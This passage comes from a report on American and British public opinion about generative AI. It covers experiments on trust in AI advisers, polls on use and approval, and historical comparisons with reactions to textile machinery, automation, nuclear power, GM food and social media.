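|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | One they had right and were sure of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
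| 3 (97 students) | One they had right and were sure of | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser (140 adults) | One they were sure of, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser (123 adults) | One they were sure of, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment was the hardest test for the AI, because it had to talk people out of a correct answer that they were 95% sure of on average. Among people who had learned the correct answers along the way, an adviser with a perfect record succeeded 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong succeeded 21% of the time. Among people who had not learned them, the reliable adviser succeeded 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

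In the second experiment, the AI's record made no difference. Participants were so unsure of their answer that they would have switched about 40% of the time by chance, but close to 90% switched whatever the AI's record. Even in the first experiment, where people learned that the AI had been wrong four times in a row, 61% followed it on a question they were unsure of. They knew its record, rating how often it had been wrong at 5.6 on a seven-point scale. The researchers conclude that trust in AI starts high and falls only when people get evidence of mistakes.

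The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. The AI was already ahead, 83% to 50%, in the first conversation in which the adviser disagreed, before either had a track record. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a person, but 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly.

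These results seem to conflict with an older finding called algorithm aversion. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes tended to choose human judgment instead, even when the program was more accurate. The results differ mainly because Dietvorst's participants watched the program fail, while Jones's students in the second experiment couldn't tell that the AI had failed. A chatbot can also give arguments for its answer, which a forecast doesn't include.

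A trace of the older pattern appears in the fourth experiment. The AI's success rate was 35 percentage points lower if half its earlier advice had been wrong, while a human adviser's was six points lower. Even so, the AI with the poor record (55%) did at least as well as the human with the perfect one (51%).

Everyday use is probably closer to the experiments without feedback, because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know and may never find out whether advice on a diet or a job application was right. However, the AI in these experiments was trying to persuade people, and most participants were psychology students, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to ordinary chatbots.

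Warnings about AI errors are a weak substitute for feedback. In studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students relied on its diagnoses. Citing sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, while explanations alone made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Kelley and colleagues found that people disliked vague reminders that AI makes mistakes and preferred practical advice to double-check results.

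### Does distrust of the answers become dislike of AI?

People who distrust AI's answers are more negative about AI as a whole, according to the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) by the research organization NORC. In November 2025, NORC asked 1,090 American adults how much they trusted information from AI and what they thought AI would do to society over the next 20 years.

| Trust in information from AI | Share of adults | Expect AI to make society worse |
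|---|---|---|
| Some or a lot | 50% | 39% |
| Not much | 31% | 67% |
| None | 19% | 74% |

Only 5% of adults had a lot of trust in AI's information. Distrust of that information is strongly linked to pessimism about AI's effect on society, but it leaves much of the pessimism unexplained. More than a third of the people who expected AI to make society worse had at least some trust in its information. If all adults had been as optimistic as the half with at least some trust, 39% would still have been pessimists, instead of 54%. Distrust could therefore account for at most about 15 of the 54 points, and some of that difference surely comes from people who doubt what AI says because they dislike it.

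Low trust in AI's information went with pessimism in some groups but not in others. Adults aged 30 to 44 were the least trusting age group in the survey, at 42%, and the most pessimistic, at 64%. But 61% of college graduates trusted AI's information, compared with 41% of people with no more than a high school education, and the two groups were almost equally pessimistic, at 54% and 52%. Adults under 30, whose opinion of AI has worsened most in other polls, were as trusting as any age group.

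Experiments provide little evidence on whether AI's errors contribute to the backlash, because they usually measure trust in one adviser. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who learned that their AI had always been wrong liked it less than did people whose AI had always been right. In the third, people got no feedback, and the AI's record made no significant difference to how much they liked it, presumably because they didn't notice its errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study of car shoppers who enjoyed searching with AI more than with an ordinary search engine, even when their decisions were less accurate. None of these studies measured whether people's opinion of AI in general had changed.

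The change in opinion over time is harder to explain if errors are a main cause of the backlash. Gallup asked in 2023 and again in 2026 whether AI performs various tasks better than people, about as well or worse. The share answering "worse" fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice, but stayed about the same for hiring recommendations. Most of the change was toward "about as well", and people still rated AI below humans at every task asked about in both years. Homework help was the only task for which the share answering "better" rose, from 26% to 29%.

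Over the same three years, the share of adults who said AI does more harm than good ended almost where it began. If AI's poor performance were the main reason for that view, the share should have fallen as people came to think AI performed better. This is a rough test, because the changes are small and driving has little to do with chatbots. Gallup's report also compares the ratings only for 2023 and 2026, so it can't show whether people thought better of AI's performance in 2025, when fewer of them saw it as harmful. Growing respect for AI's abilities may also have improved opinion while something else worsened it. Quinnipiac's polls show a similar split over a shorter period, with trust in AI's answers steady while expectations of harm grew.

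## Whether use and knowledge make people like AI more

Much of the advice on ending the backlash rests on the knowledge-deficit view, which holds that people dislike AI because they don't understand it and that information or practice would change their minds. Lehane's proposal that companies explain how AI will benefit people and their families is one example. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that most people make a similar assumption. In each of four groups they surveyed, including business students and LinkedIn users, between 64% and 74% said that people who know more about AI want to use it more. All 36 senior executives they surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed new AI products at people who knew more about AI.

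The rival view is that people object to AI because of their values or what they could lose. Someone can understand AI well and still oppose it because they think a teacher should be human or expect to lose work. Stewart and Tanner think this is true of young adults, who they say know AI well and want protection for workers, creators and the environment. They argue that executives who soften their predictions about jobs have misunderstood the problem.

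*Why (not) use AI?* (2025) offers some support for the rival view. Participants judged whether developers should build particular AI systems and explained why. Those who appealed to a rule about right and wrong, instead of weighing harms and benefits, tended to be more opposed. Participants found AI teachers and AI lawyers the least acceptable. One would have turned against an AI teacher if schools used it to replace human teachers and save money. Better information about the software would not answer that objection. But people who already find a use of AI unacceptable may cite a rule to justify their opinion.

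### More use, but no more approval

If the knowledge-deficit view were right and nothing else had changed, Americans should have come to like AI more as they used it and heard more about it. The table compares measures of use and knowledge with two measures of opinion.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots (Pew) | 33% (summer 2024) | 49% (February 2026) |
| Have used at least one major AI tool (Rutgers) | 50% (November 2024) | 72% (July 2026) |
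| Have heard or read a lot about AI (Pew) | 26% (2022) | 48% (February 2026) |
| Call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI (Gallup) | 64% (2024) | 70% (May 2026) |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 51% (August 2024) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Say AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) |

Pew changed its question about chatbots between the two surveys, but this probably doesn't explain the increase in use, because the 2024 question was broader. It asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, so it included those who had tried one once and given up. Even with use at 49%, pessimists about AI's effect on society outnumbered optimists by 40% to 16%.

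Opinion of AI is more favorable in some polls. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. Even in that poll, more people used AI every week than viewed it favorably.

### How approval can fall when users are happier

Within a single survey, people who use AI usually like it more than people who don't. The gap is especially wide in Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29. The table shows the share who agreed that AI makes them feel each emotion.

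| Emotion | Daily users | People who never use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 69% | 28% |
| Excited | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 38% | 2% |
| Anxious | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 18% | 59% |

This gap between users and non-users could arise because people who expect to like AI try it first (selection) or because using AI improves people's opinion of it (exposure). In either case, approval could still fall in the country as a whole.

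Suppose that 30 of a town's 100 adults use AI. Eighteen of the users approve of it, as do 21 of the 70 non-users. Then 20 non-users, eight of whom already approved of AI, start using it. Later, bad news about jobs turns six users and three non-users against it.

| Stage | Users who approve | Non-users who approve | All adults who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 18 of 30 (60%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 39% |
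| After 20 more people start using AI | 26 of 50 (52%) | 13 of 50 (26%) | 39% |
| After nine people change their minds | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 30% |

At every stage, users are twice as likely as non-users to approve of AI, yet approval in the town falls from 39% to 30% while use rises from 30% to 50%. In the second stage, approval falls among both users and non-users even though nobody has changed their mind. The new users are less likely to approve than the early users but more likely to approve than the remaining non-users, so their move lowers the average in both groups. It doesn't change the town's overall approval, which falls only when people change their minds.

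Even if using AI makes people like it more, the effect on national opinion would be small. In Annenberg's summer survey, light users were 14 points less likely than non-users to expect AI to be bad for the country, and heavy users were 25 points less likely. If use caused the whole difference, the 16% of adults who took up chatbots between 2024 and 2026 would have cut the share of adults with this negative view by about two points if all became light users, or four if all became heavy users. Gallup's measure of harm rose eight points in a single year, so other influences could easily have outweighed the effect of wider use.

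### Does using AI change minds?

An experiment can separate the effect of using AI from the tendency of people who already like it to use it more. In mid-2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia studied 1,041 British adults of working age and had some of them try generative AI (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). Those who tried it became more positive about it and felt no more at risk from it. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy, so liking AI more did not make them want less protection.

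This is the best evidence here that exposure improves opinion, but it describes reactions to a new product. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* points out that employers had not yet built such tools deeply into their work, and that people may feel more at risk as employers do so.

Longer use seems less likely to make people like AI. Among Gallup's daily users aged 14 to 29, the share who felt excited about AI fell by 18 points between 2025 and 2026, and the share who felt hopeful fell by 11. The proportion of young people using AI daily barely changed, so an influx of less enthusiastic new users is unlikely to explain the fall. Many regular users must have lost enthusiasm. Daily users did not become noticeably angrier or more anxious, however. Anger rose by nine points among young people as a whole, so most of that increase came from people who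 use AI less often.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. They came to feel more dependent on AI, while both their positive and their negative attitudes toward it weakened. Using AI may therefore weaken strong feelings of either kind. But the group was small and its members were exposed to the same news during the study, so the researchers can't attribute the change to use alone.

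Comparing men and women provides another rough test. In 2024 men were 11 points more likely than women to use chatbots, but by February 2026 the rates were almost equal, at 50% of men and 47% of women. Gottfried and colleagues still found women more negative, with 43% expecting AI to harm society, compared with 36% of men. Some of this difference could be because more men use chatbots daily (27%, compared with 20% of women).

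### What knowledge does

Using AI does not seem to teach people much about it. The Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right on average, and adults as a whole got 48%. Yet 82% of daily users and 59% of all adults said they understood the basics. Surveys that ask people to rate their own knowledge are therefore largely measuring confidence.

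The strongest evidence for the knowledge-deficit view is that AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public. In 2024 Pew found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, according to The Next Web (2026). But people who choose a career in AI probably liked it to begin with, and they stand to gain from its success.

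Among ordinary adults, hearing about AI has a much weaker link to approval. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 20% of those who had heard a lot about AI expected it to be good for society, compared with 13% of those who had heard a little. The two groups were almost equally likely to expect harm (39% and 41%). Half of the few who had heard nothing were unsure, so hearing about AI may mainly lead people to form an opinion, without making that opinion favorable.

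Tully and colleagues tested knowledge directly, with quizzes about how AI works and where companies use it. In most of their studies, people who scored lower were more willing to use AI. Among 234 American undergraduates, willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments was about half a point lower on a five-point scale for every ten additional correct answers out of 25. The researchers think AI seems more magical, and so more awe-inspiring, to people who don't know how software without feelings can write a poem. For tasks that don't seem to require human qualities, people who knew more were keener to use AI.

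Willingness to use AI is different from approval of it, and the results on fear slightly favor the knowledge-deficit view. In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored higher on knowledge of AI considered it more capable and were less afraid of its impact on humanity, but differences in knowledge accounted for only about 1% of the differences in fear. Even this small link may not be an effect of knowledge, because none of the studies randomly assigned some people to learn more about AI.

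Information can still calm a particular worry. In the experiment by Arntz and her colleagues, people feared less for jobs after learning about research findings on automation. Correcting an exaggerated fear may help, but teaching people how chatbots work could make the technology seem less magical.

Better instructions would probably not win over most people who avoid chatbots. Six in ten non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason for not using them, while less than a third said the same about not knowing how. Gallup recommends structured practice that builds skill, rather than access alone, but its survey did not test whether such training improves people's opinion of AI.

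### Good for me, bad for society

Many people view AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. In the October 2026 Ipsos poll, 50% of adults called AI good for themselves and 42% called it good for society, so at least 8% held the first view without the second. The gap exists in both parties and among independents. ABC News reports that 63% of Democrats called AI bad for society and 55% called it bad for them personally. Among independents, the figures were 58% and 49%. Among Republicans, 51% called AI good for society and 57% called it good for them personally.

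In Pew's survey, 30% of adults, or about six in ten chatbot users, said chatbots help their productivity, and 5% of adults said chatbots hurt it. Only 23% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on them over the next 20 years, so at least 7% must find chatbots helpful now without expecting AI to benefit them in the long run.

One explanation is that the benefits go to the user and the harms fall on other people. An office worker can save an hour with a chatbot and still expect it to leave the next graduate without a job. The Wisconsin survey of October 2025 fits this explanation, since respondents expected similar benefits for themselves and for society but much greater risks for society than for themselves. But people also judge their own lives from experience and the country from the news, and may think that misfortune happens to others. The surveys can't separate these explanations.

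Expectations of personal benefit also vary with income. Among upper-income adults in Pew's survey, 34% expected AI to be good for them and 24% expected it to be bad. Among lower-income adults, 17% expected good and 32% bad. This supports the view that people's interests affect their attitudes to AI, although chatbot use may also explain the difference, since 66% of upper-income adults use chatbots, compared with 41% of lower-income adults.

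In September 2026, Quinnipiac University again found that more people expected AI to do harm than good in their own day-to-day lives. In Britain, *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that 77% of 2,002 adults were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% were both. The respondents came from a commercial online panel and 93% had used a chatbot, so the figures describe chatbot users better than the British public.

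### Why people use what they dislike

The number of people who use AI is a poor guide to how many approve of it, partly because some have little choice. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI, and 44% used it for work. If everyone required to use AI does so, about seven in ten of those who use it for work are required to. Among all daily users, 48% were worried about AI, close to the 50% of all adults who were. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us".

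Job prospects may also explain why young people who use AI can resent it more than older users do. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski said that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest, and suggested that shrinking prospects for entry-level workers may be why. Someone in mid-career can play with AI without feeling threatened by it.

Students face similar pressure. In Gallup's survey, 52% of school students thought they would need to know how to use AI in further education. Eight in ten young people said that AI designed to complete tasks faster was likely to make learning more difficult in the future, yet 51% used AI at least weekly, so at least three in ten held this view and still used AI every week. A student who stops using a chatbot loses the time it saves, and classmates can keep using it, so a person can reasonably want everyone to use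 AI less without wanting to be the only one who does.

Other people use AI because a company has made it the default, as with search summaries and assistants they did not ask for. One in ten adults told Pew they were not sure whether they had ever read an AI summary.

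## How people reacted to earlier technologies

The history of earlier technologies gives only partial support for expecting critics of generative AI to come round without changes to the products or the way companies sell them. Many new technologies met hostility at first and later became ordinary. Opinion of computers probably improved as they spread, but opinion of nuclear power worsened for about a decade and took several more to recover. After some twenty years of eating genetically modified food, half of Americans still thought it was worse for their health.

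### Textile machinery and the Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. They named themselves after Ned Ludd, an apprentice who supposedly smashed a knitting machine. People now use the word for anyone who dislikes technology or can't work it, but many Luddites were skilled machine operators. One of their usual targets, the stocking frame, was already more than 200 years old, according to Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against*. They attacked manufacturers who used machines to get around customary labor practices. They wanted good-quality cloth, made by workers who had served an apprenticeship and earned a decent wage.

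Fear of being replaced by machines was only one reason workers rioted, and Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) argue in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* that later accounts greatly exaggerate it. In Nottingham, where the Luddite riots began, workers cared more about low wages. In Lancashire, the machines were a convenient target in a dispute with employers. Only the well-organized wool croppers of Yorkshire clearly set out to slow mechanization. Farm laborers who rioted in the early 1830s were angry about cheap Irish labor as well as steam-powered threshing machines, and their protest was one of the few that did slow the adoption of machines.

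Home workers lost the most. Factories wiped out handloom weaving and small knitting workshops quite quickly after 1815, and home workers' incomes fell while factory wages rose. In Bolton, a weaver who could expect six shillings a day in 1792 was earning less than six shillings a week by 1826. Mokyr and colleagues note that the change was over in about a generation and that new industries eventually employed the weavers' children. By one estimate they cite, British wages in the mid-1850s were still less than 30% above their level in the 1780s.

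Nobody polled the Luddites or their neighbors, so we can't tell whether their opinion of the machines softened with time. The end of the riots is poor evidence of a change in opinion, because Parliament had made machine-breaking punishable by death and the government had sent thousands of soldiers to guard the factories.

### The automation scare of the 1950s and 1960s

The first warnings that computers would threaten jobs came when hardly anyone had seen a computer. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that automatic machines would compete with workers as slave labor does, and would cause unemployment that made the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke", according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon forecast that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1964 a group of 35 intellectuals,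 activists and technologists wrote to President Johnson that a "cybernation revolution" was under way, and asked for a guaranteed national income.

Newspapers and magazines wrote about automation when unemployment was high. According to one press report from the time, reprinted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014), many labor experts put much of the blame for 5.4 million people being out of work on automation. Union leaders were calmer at first. Walter Reuther of the United Auto Workers hoped machines would take over the dirtiest and dullest jobs, but he grew more worried as factory jobs kept disappearing.

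Ordinary workers seem to have worried much less than the people writing about them. In a 1965 Harris poll, 8% of Americans said they felt threatened by automation at work, and more than three-quarters said it would make no difference. Marist Poll's *Time Machine* compares this with the 56% who told Quinnipiac in 2025 that AI would reduce job opportunities, but the 1965 question was about people's own work and the 2025 question was about the whole country. A closer match is the 30% of workers who told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that they were concerned AI might make their own job obsolete. People can be concerned without feeling threatened, so the true increase may be smaller than the 22-point gap between the two polls.

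Most of the increase, whatever its size, came before chatbots. Ipsos' *Americans Getting Less Concerned, More Upbeat About Automation* found that 26% of employed Americans worried about losing their job to automation in 2018, down from 35% a year earlier. The 2017 figure is higher than Quinnipiac's for AI in 2026. Pessimism about the country's jobs is also older than ChatGPT. In a 2017 Pew survey, 72% of adults were worried about a future in which machines do many human jobs and 33% were enthusiastic, according to the Benton Institute's *Automation in Everyday Life*. The full report on that survey, *Automation in Everyday Life* (Smith and Anderson, 2017), found that 76% expected inequality to get worse in such a future. Two years later, 48% told Pew that automation had mostly hurt American workers and 22% that it had helped them, as quoted by the Aspen Institute.

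The scare of the 1960s ended abruptly. In 1966, Johnson's commission on automation responded to forecasts of economic transformation by writing, "We dissent from this view." It had looked at the 36 largest industries and judged that 16 of them were unlikely to see any automation in the next decade. Unemployment, which the letter to Johnson had blamed on machines, fell to 3.4% during the Vietnam War, and public debate moved on to other subjects. The American Interest points out that automation did begin to take a heavy toll on American industry after the recession of 1973–74, when there was no longer much debate about it. Few people had any experience with the technology that could have reassured them, since the country had only about 16,000 computers when the debate stopped.

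### Nuclear power

Nuclear power has the longest polling record of the earlier cases. Local residents and activist groups objected to it mainly because of accidents and radioactive waste, and job loss was rarely a concern. Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, blames the public's apprehension on past accidents, a growing mistrust of institutions, and "misrepresentations by the nuclear industry", which had promised safe operation, cheap electricity and no insurmountable problem with waste. He does not separate the effects of these three causes, so his article can't show how much the overselling mattered on its own.

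The table combines national polls. The 1976 result on building more plants comes from HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, the 1978 result from Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* and the 1999 result from Rosa. The rest are Gallup polls. The most recent were published in Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* and Gallup (2026).

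| Date | What people had to judge | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Building more nuclear plants | 48% | 31% |
| June 1976 | A nuclear plant in their area | 42% | 45% |
| October 1978 | A nuclear plant in their community | 35% | 56% |
| April 1979 | A nuclear plant in their area | 33% | 60% |
| June 1986 | A nuclear plant in their area | 23% | 73% |
| March 1999 | Building more nuclear plants | 26% | 60% |
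| March 2001 | A nuclear plant in their area | 34% | 63% |
| March 2025 | Using nuclear energy for electricity | 61% | 35% |
| March 2026 | A nuclear plant in their area | 45% | 53% |

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened on March 28, 1979, and the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986. Opposition was higher after each, but most Americans already opposed a local plant five months before Three Mile Island. Chernobyl's effect is less clear. Rosa wrote in his 2001 article that it turned ambivalence into firm opposition. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, drawing on his analysis of 26 years of polls, reported that Chernobyl had little effect and that opposition to new plants had grown strongly in the early 1980s, as the superpowers built up nuclear weapons in Europe. Fear of nuclear weapons may have increased opposition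 to nuclear power.

Question wording affects polls on nuclear power as much as it does polls on AI. In the same year that 26% favored building more nuclear plants, 45% told the Associated Press they supported using nuclear energy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*. Large majorities expected nuclear power to be important in the future. Rosa warns against reading that as approval, because people can expect a technology to matter and still oppose building another power station. The same caution applies to reading Americans' belief that AI will transform the country as approval of AI.

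Support for nuclear power came back slowly. It reached 62% in 2010, fell to 44% in 2016 and stood at 61% in 2025. Gallup suggests that energy prices played a part, since support was lowest when gas was cheap and rose during the recent inflation. If that is right, people warmed to nuclear power when they needed it, and familiarity alone does not explain the recovery. More people still oppose a local nuclear plant than support one, but in Gallup's March 2026 polling it was much less unpopular than a local AI data center, which 71% opposed.

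### Genetically modified food

Scientists make genetically modified (GM) crops by altering a plant's genes directly in the laboratory. American farmers adopted them quickly, planting them on 17% of soybean land in 1997 and on more than 90% ten years later. European shoppers, environmental groups and some farmers objected, and the European Union approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004. The critics feared harm to health and wildlife, disliked tampering with nature and did not want a few seed companies to control farming. British officials had recently given false reassurances about mad cow disease, so the public had little trust in what they said about GM food.

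Job losses and visible failures cannot explain this reaction, because few people stood to lose work and scientists had not linked the approved crops to illness. The companies did promise a great deal, including less pesticide and more food for the poor, but the first crops mainly helped farmers control weeds and pests. Shoppers could see a possible risk and no benefit to themselves.

Opinion of GM crops did not improve as they spread. In a 2014 Pew survey, 57% of American adults considered GM food unsafe to eat, while 88% of scientists considered it safe. The share of American adults who thought it was worse for their health than other food rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. By then, most Americans had been eating GM ingredients for about two decades, often without knowing it, because federal rules did not require labels until 2022. People can't get used to a technology they don't know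 they are using, and this may also apply to generative AI in customer service or search results, which some people don't recognize.

### Computers, the internet and social media

In a 1971 survey, a majority of Americans thought computers were improving life, but 54% agreed that computers "dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number", according to *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972). Students at Berkeley had made the punch card, then used to feed data into computers, a symbol of the same complaint. Four years after the survey, the hobbyist magazine Creative Computing repeated the question and found that only 37% of adults agreed, as reported in its *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976).

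Readers of such a magazine, or people they knew, would naturally like computers more than the public did, so that difference may not mean that approval rose with use. The age pattern within the magazine's survey is more informative. Young people were gloomier than adults, with 40% agreeing that computers dehumanize society and 31% disagreeing, while 37% of adults agreed and 50% disagreed. Young people were also more doubtful that computers would create as many jobs as they eliminated. Young adults' wariness of AI may therefore be less new than it seems, though one hobbyist survey is thin evidence.

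People greeted the personal computer with a good deal of enthusiasm, though some experts were uneasy. In the early 1980s the head of an AI research center told Time that the machine could "greatly increase the forces of both good and evil" (*The Computer Moves In*). Job loss was not a major theme, partly because the new machines did not immediately threaten jobs.

With the internet and social media, by contrast, people kept using the technology while thinking worse of it. Pew found that the share of internet users who thought the internet had been mostly good for society fell from 76% in 2014 to 70% in 2018, while the share who said it had been good for them personally hardly changed (90% and 88%). About 5% of American adults used social media in 2005 and 72% in 2021, but in 2020, 64% told Pew that it had a mostly negative effect on how things were going in the country, and 10% said the effect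 was mostly positive. Critics, including parents, politicians, researchers and many users, complained of false information, lost privacy and harm to teenagers' mental health, problems that had little to do with whether the products worked.

Pew did not ask those questions when the internet and social media were as new as chatbots are now. Nor did it ask whether people were more concerned than excited about them, so nobody can compare the figures for AI with figures for Facebook when it was equally new.

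### Four accounts of resistance

The social psychologist Martin Bauer studied resistance to nuclear power, computing and biotechnology in the 1990s and compared it to pain, which directs attention to an injury and makes a person change what they are doing. Bauer argued that developers can likewise learn from resistance that something is wrong and roughly where, but they lose this information if they treat resistance as ignorance. If his account applies to generative AI, complaints should cluster around particular uses and ease when developers or lawmakers fix the problems.

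Objections to generative AI clearly cluster around particular issues. People object far more to AI-made actors in advertisements than to AI-assisted drafts, and most of all to data centers in their own town. There is less evidence so far that complaints ease once a problem is fixed, and some, such as the fear of dependence, have no obvious fix.

Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation who taught at Harvard, argued that people usually oppose a new technology because they expect to lose income, status or a way of life, and seldom just because it is new. He argued that they oppose it most strongly when the gains seem to go to a few. In one of his examples, the American musicians' union stopped its members from making records in 1942 because records were replacing live players.

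Hollywood's strikes over AI in 2023 fit that pattern closely, and so do the illustrators' protests. Juma's account fits the public as a whole less well. It predicts that the workers most exposed to AI will be the most hostile, but in Quinnipiac's poll blue-collar workers feared less for their jobs than white-collar workers and were, if anything, more negative about AI. The account fits better if losses include skills and human contact, which people name more often than jobs. But if anything people value can count as a loss, the theory is hard to prove wrong.

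Roger Kasperson and his colleagues proposed in 1988 that society amplifies some risks and dampens others. News of a hazard passes through journalists, scientists, campaigners, officials and friends, each of whom may make it seem larger or smaller. The reaction then leads to new regulations, lost sales or distrust of similar technologies. Nobody died in the Three Mile Island accident, for example, but Gallup found that the share of Americans who wanted nuclear plants to cut back their operations until stricter rules were in place rose from 40% in 1976 to 66% after it. The share fell to 55% by 1980 and was back at 66% after Chernobyl. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power*, complained that activists and above all the mass media had taken over a debate in which most experts still supported the technology. AI experts are likewise far more optimistic about AI than the public is.

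If amplification applies to generative AI, concern should jump after dramatic events, with effects on related subjects to follow. The 2023 jump in Pew's figures could be an example, since it coincided with heavy coverage. The years since fit poorly, because national concern stayed almost level even as fabricated court cases, the Air Canada ruling and a string of resignations and warnings made headlines. Annenberg's researchers also found that people who had heard more about AI were no more negative once use was taken into account. Kasperson's framework can still accommodate these results if some channels dampened the news, so a fair test would have to measure the coverage before looking at the polls.

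The psychologist Amy Orben explains why such alarms keep coming back. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes a cycle with four stages, named after the king in Greek myth who had to push the same rock uphill forever:

- The public becomes alarmed about a new technology, usually for the sake of children.
- Politicians take up the cause and pass the problem to scientists.
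- Scientists start from scratch, with little theory carried over from the last panic.
- Evidence arrives too slowly to guide policy, and a newer technology takes over the worry.

Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 17 million in 1932. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency and helped bring about restrictive laws. Adolescent aggression continued, and people later blamed it on television and then on video games.

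Orben's cycle predicts that people will accuse generative AI of weakening young minds, that politicians will commission research, and that the worry will fade when something newer appears, whatever the research finds. The first prediction fits well with the most common reason Americans gave in 2025 for rating AI's risks as high, which was that it makes people dependent or lazy. But panics in Orben's account are mostly about children, and the people raising concerns tend to think they are unaffected themselves. With AI, adults under 30 are among the most worried, and many are worried about their own studies and careers. Her account also concerns leisure, so it explains little about worries over jobs, electricity bills or the concentration of power.

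A related idea is that people distrust whatever was not around when they were growing up. In *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler tested this idea for technologies said to corrupt the young. If this distrust explained the AI backlash, concern should rise steadily with age, but in Pew's 2026 survey people aged 50 to 64 were less concerned than adults under 30.

None of the four accounts shows whether a fear is justified. The weavers were right to expect ruin, and most economists now think the forecasters of 1964 were wrong about mass unemployment, at least for their own time.

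### Generative AI beside the others

The table compares the cases on the points people most often raise when they call the reaction to generative AI unprecedented. The last column draws on polls that used different questions, so it shows only the direction of change within each case.

| Technology | Speed of adoption | Whose work it threatened | What the makers said | How easily people could avoid it | Opinion as use grew |
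|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery | Decades, then fast after 1815 | Home weavers and knitters | Little to the public, who bought cloth and not machines | Hard for workers in the trade | No polls |
| Automation, 1950s–60s | Slow, with about 16,000 US computers by the mid-1960s | Factory workers, with warnings about offices | Little, and mostly measured | Easy for most people | Few polls; the debate lapsed |
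| Nuclear power | About 20% of US electricity by 1999 | No large group | Safe and cheap, with manageable waste | Hard, since plants feed a shared grid | Fell from the 1970s, recovered after 2016 |
| GM food | 17% of US soybean land in 1997, over 90% in 2007 | No large group | Safe, with bigger harvests | Hard in the US, easier in Europe | Worsened from 2016 to 2018 |
| Personal computer and internet | Each reached 20% of people, the PC after three years and the internet after two | Clerical and factory workers, mostly later | Creativity and freedom | Easy at first, hard later | Mostly favorable; slipped for the internet after 2014 |
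| Social media | 5% of US adults in 2005, 72% in 2021 | Few directly | Connection between people | Easy alone, hard if friends use it | Mostly negative by 2020 |
| Generative AI | About 40% of working-age adults after two years | Creative and office workers, especially beginners | Great benefits, with warnings of job loss and extinction | Increasingly hard | Concern jumped in 2023, then stayed level |

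Generative AI is unusual mainly because it combines traits that earlier technologies had separately. Social media was also hard to avoid and became unpopular, but it did not threaten many people's work. Textile machinery did, but people did not encounter it throughout their daily lives.

### Faster than the computer and the internet?

The best evidence on the speed of adoption comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They surveyed about 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024, with questions modeled on those the US government had used to measure computer use since 1984. They dated each technology from its first mass-market product, which they took to be the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022.

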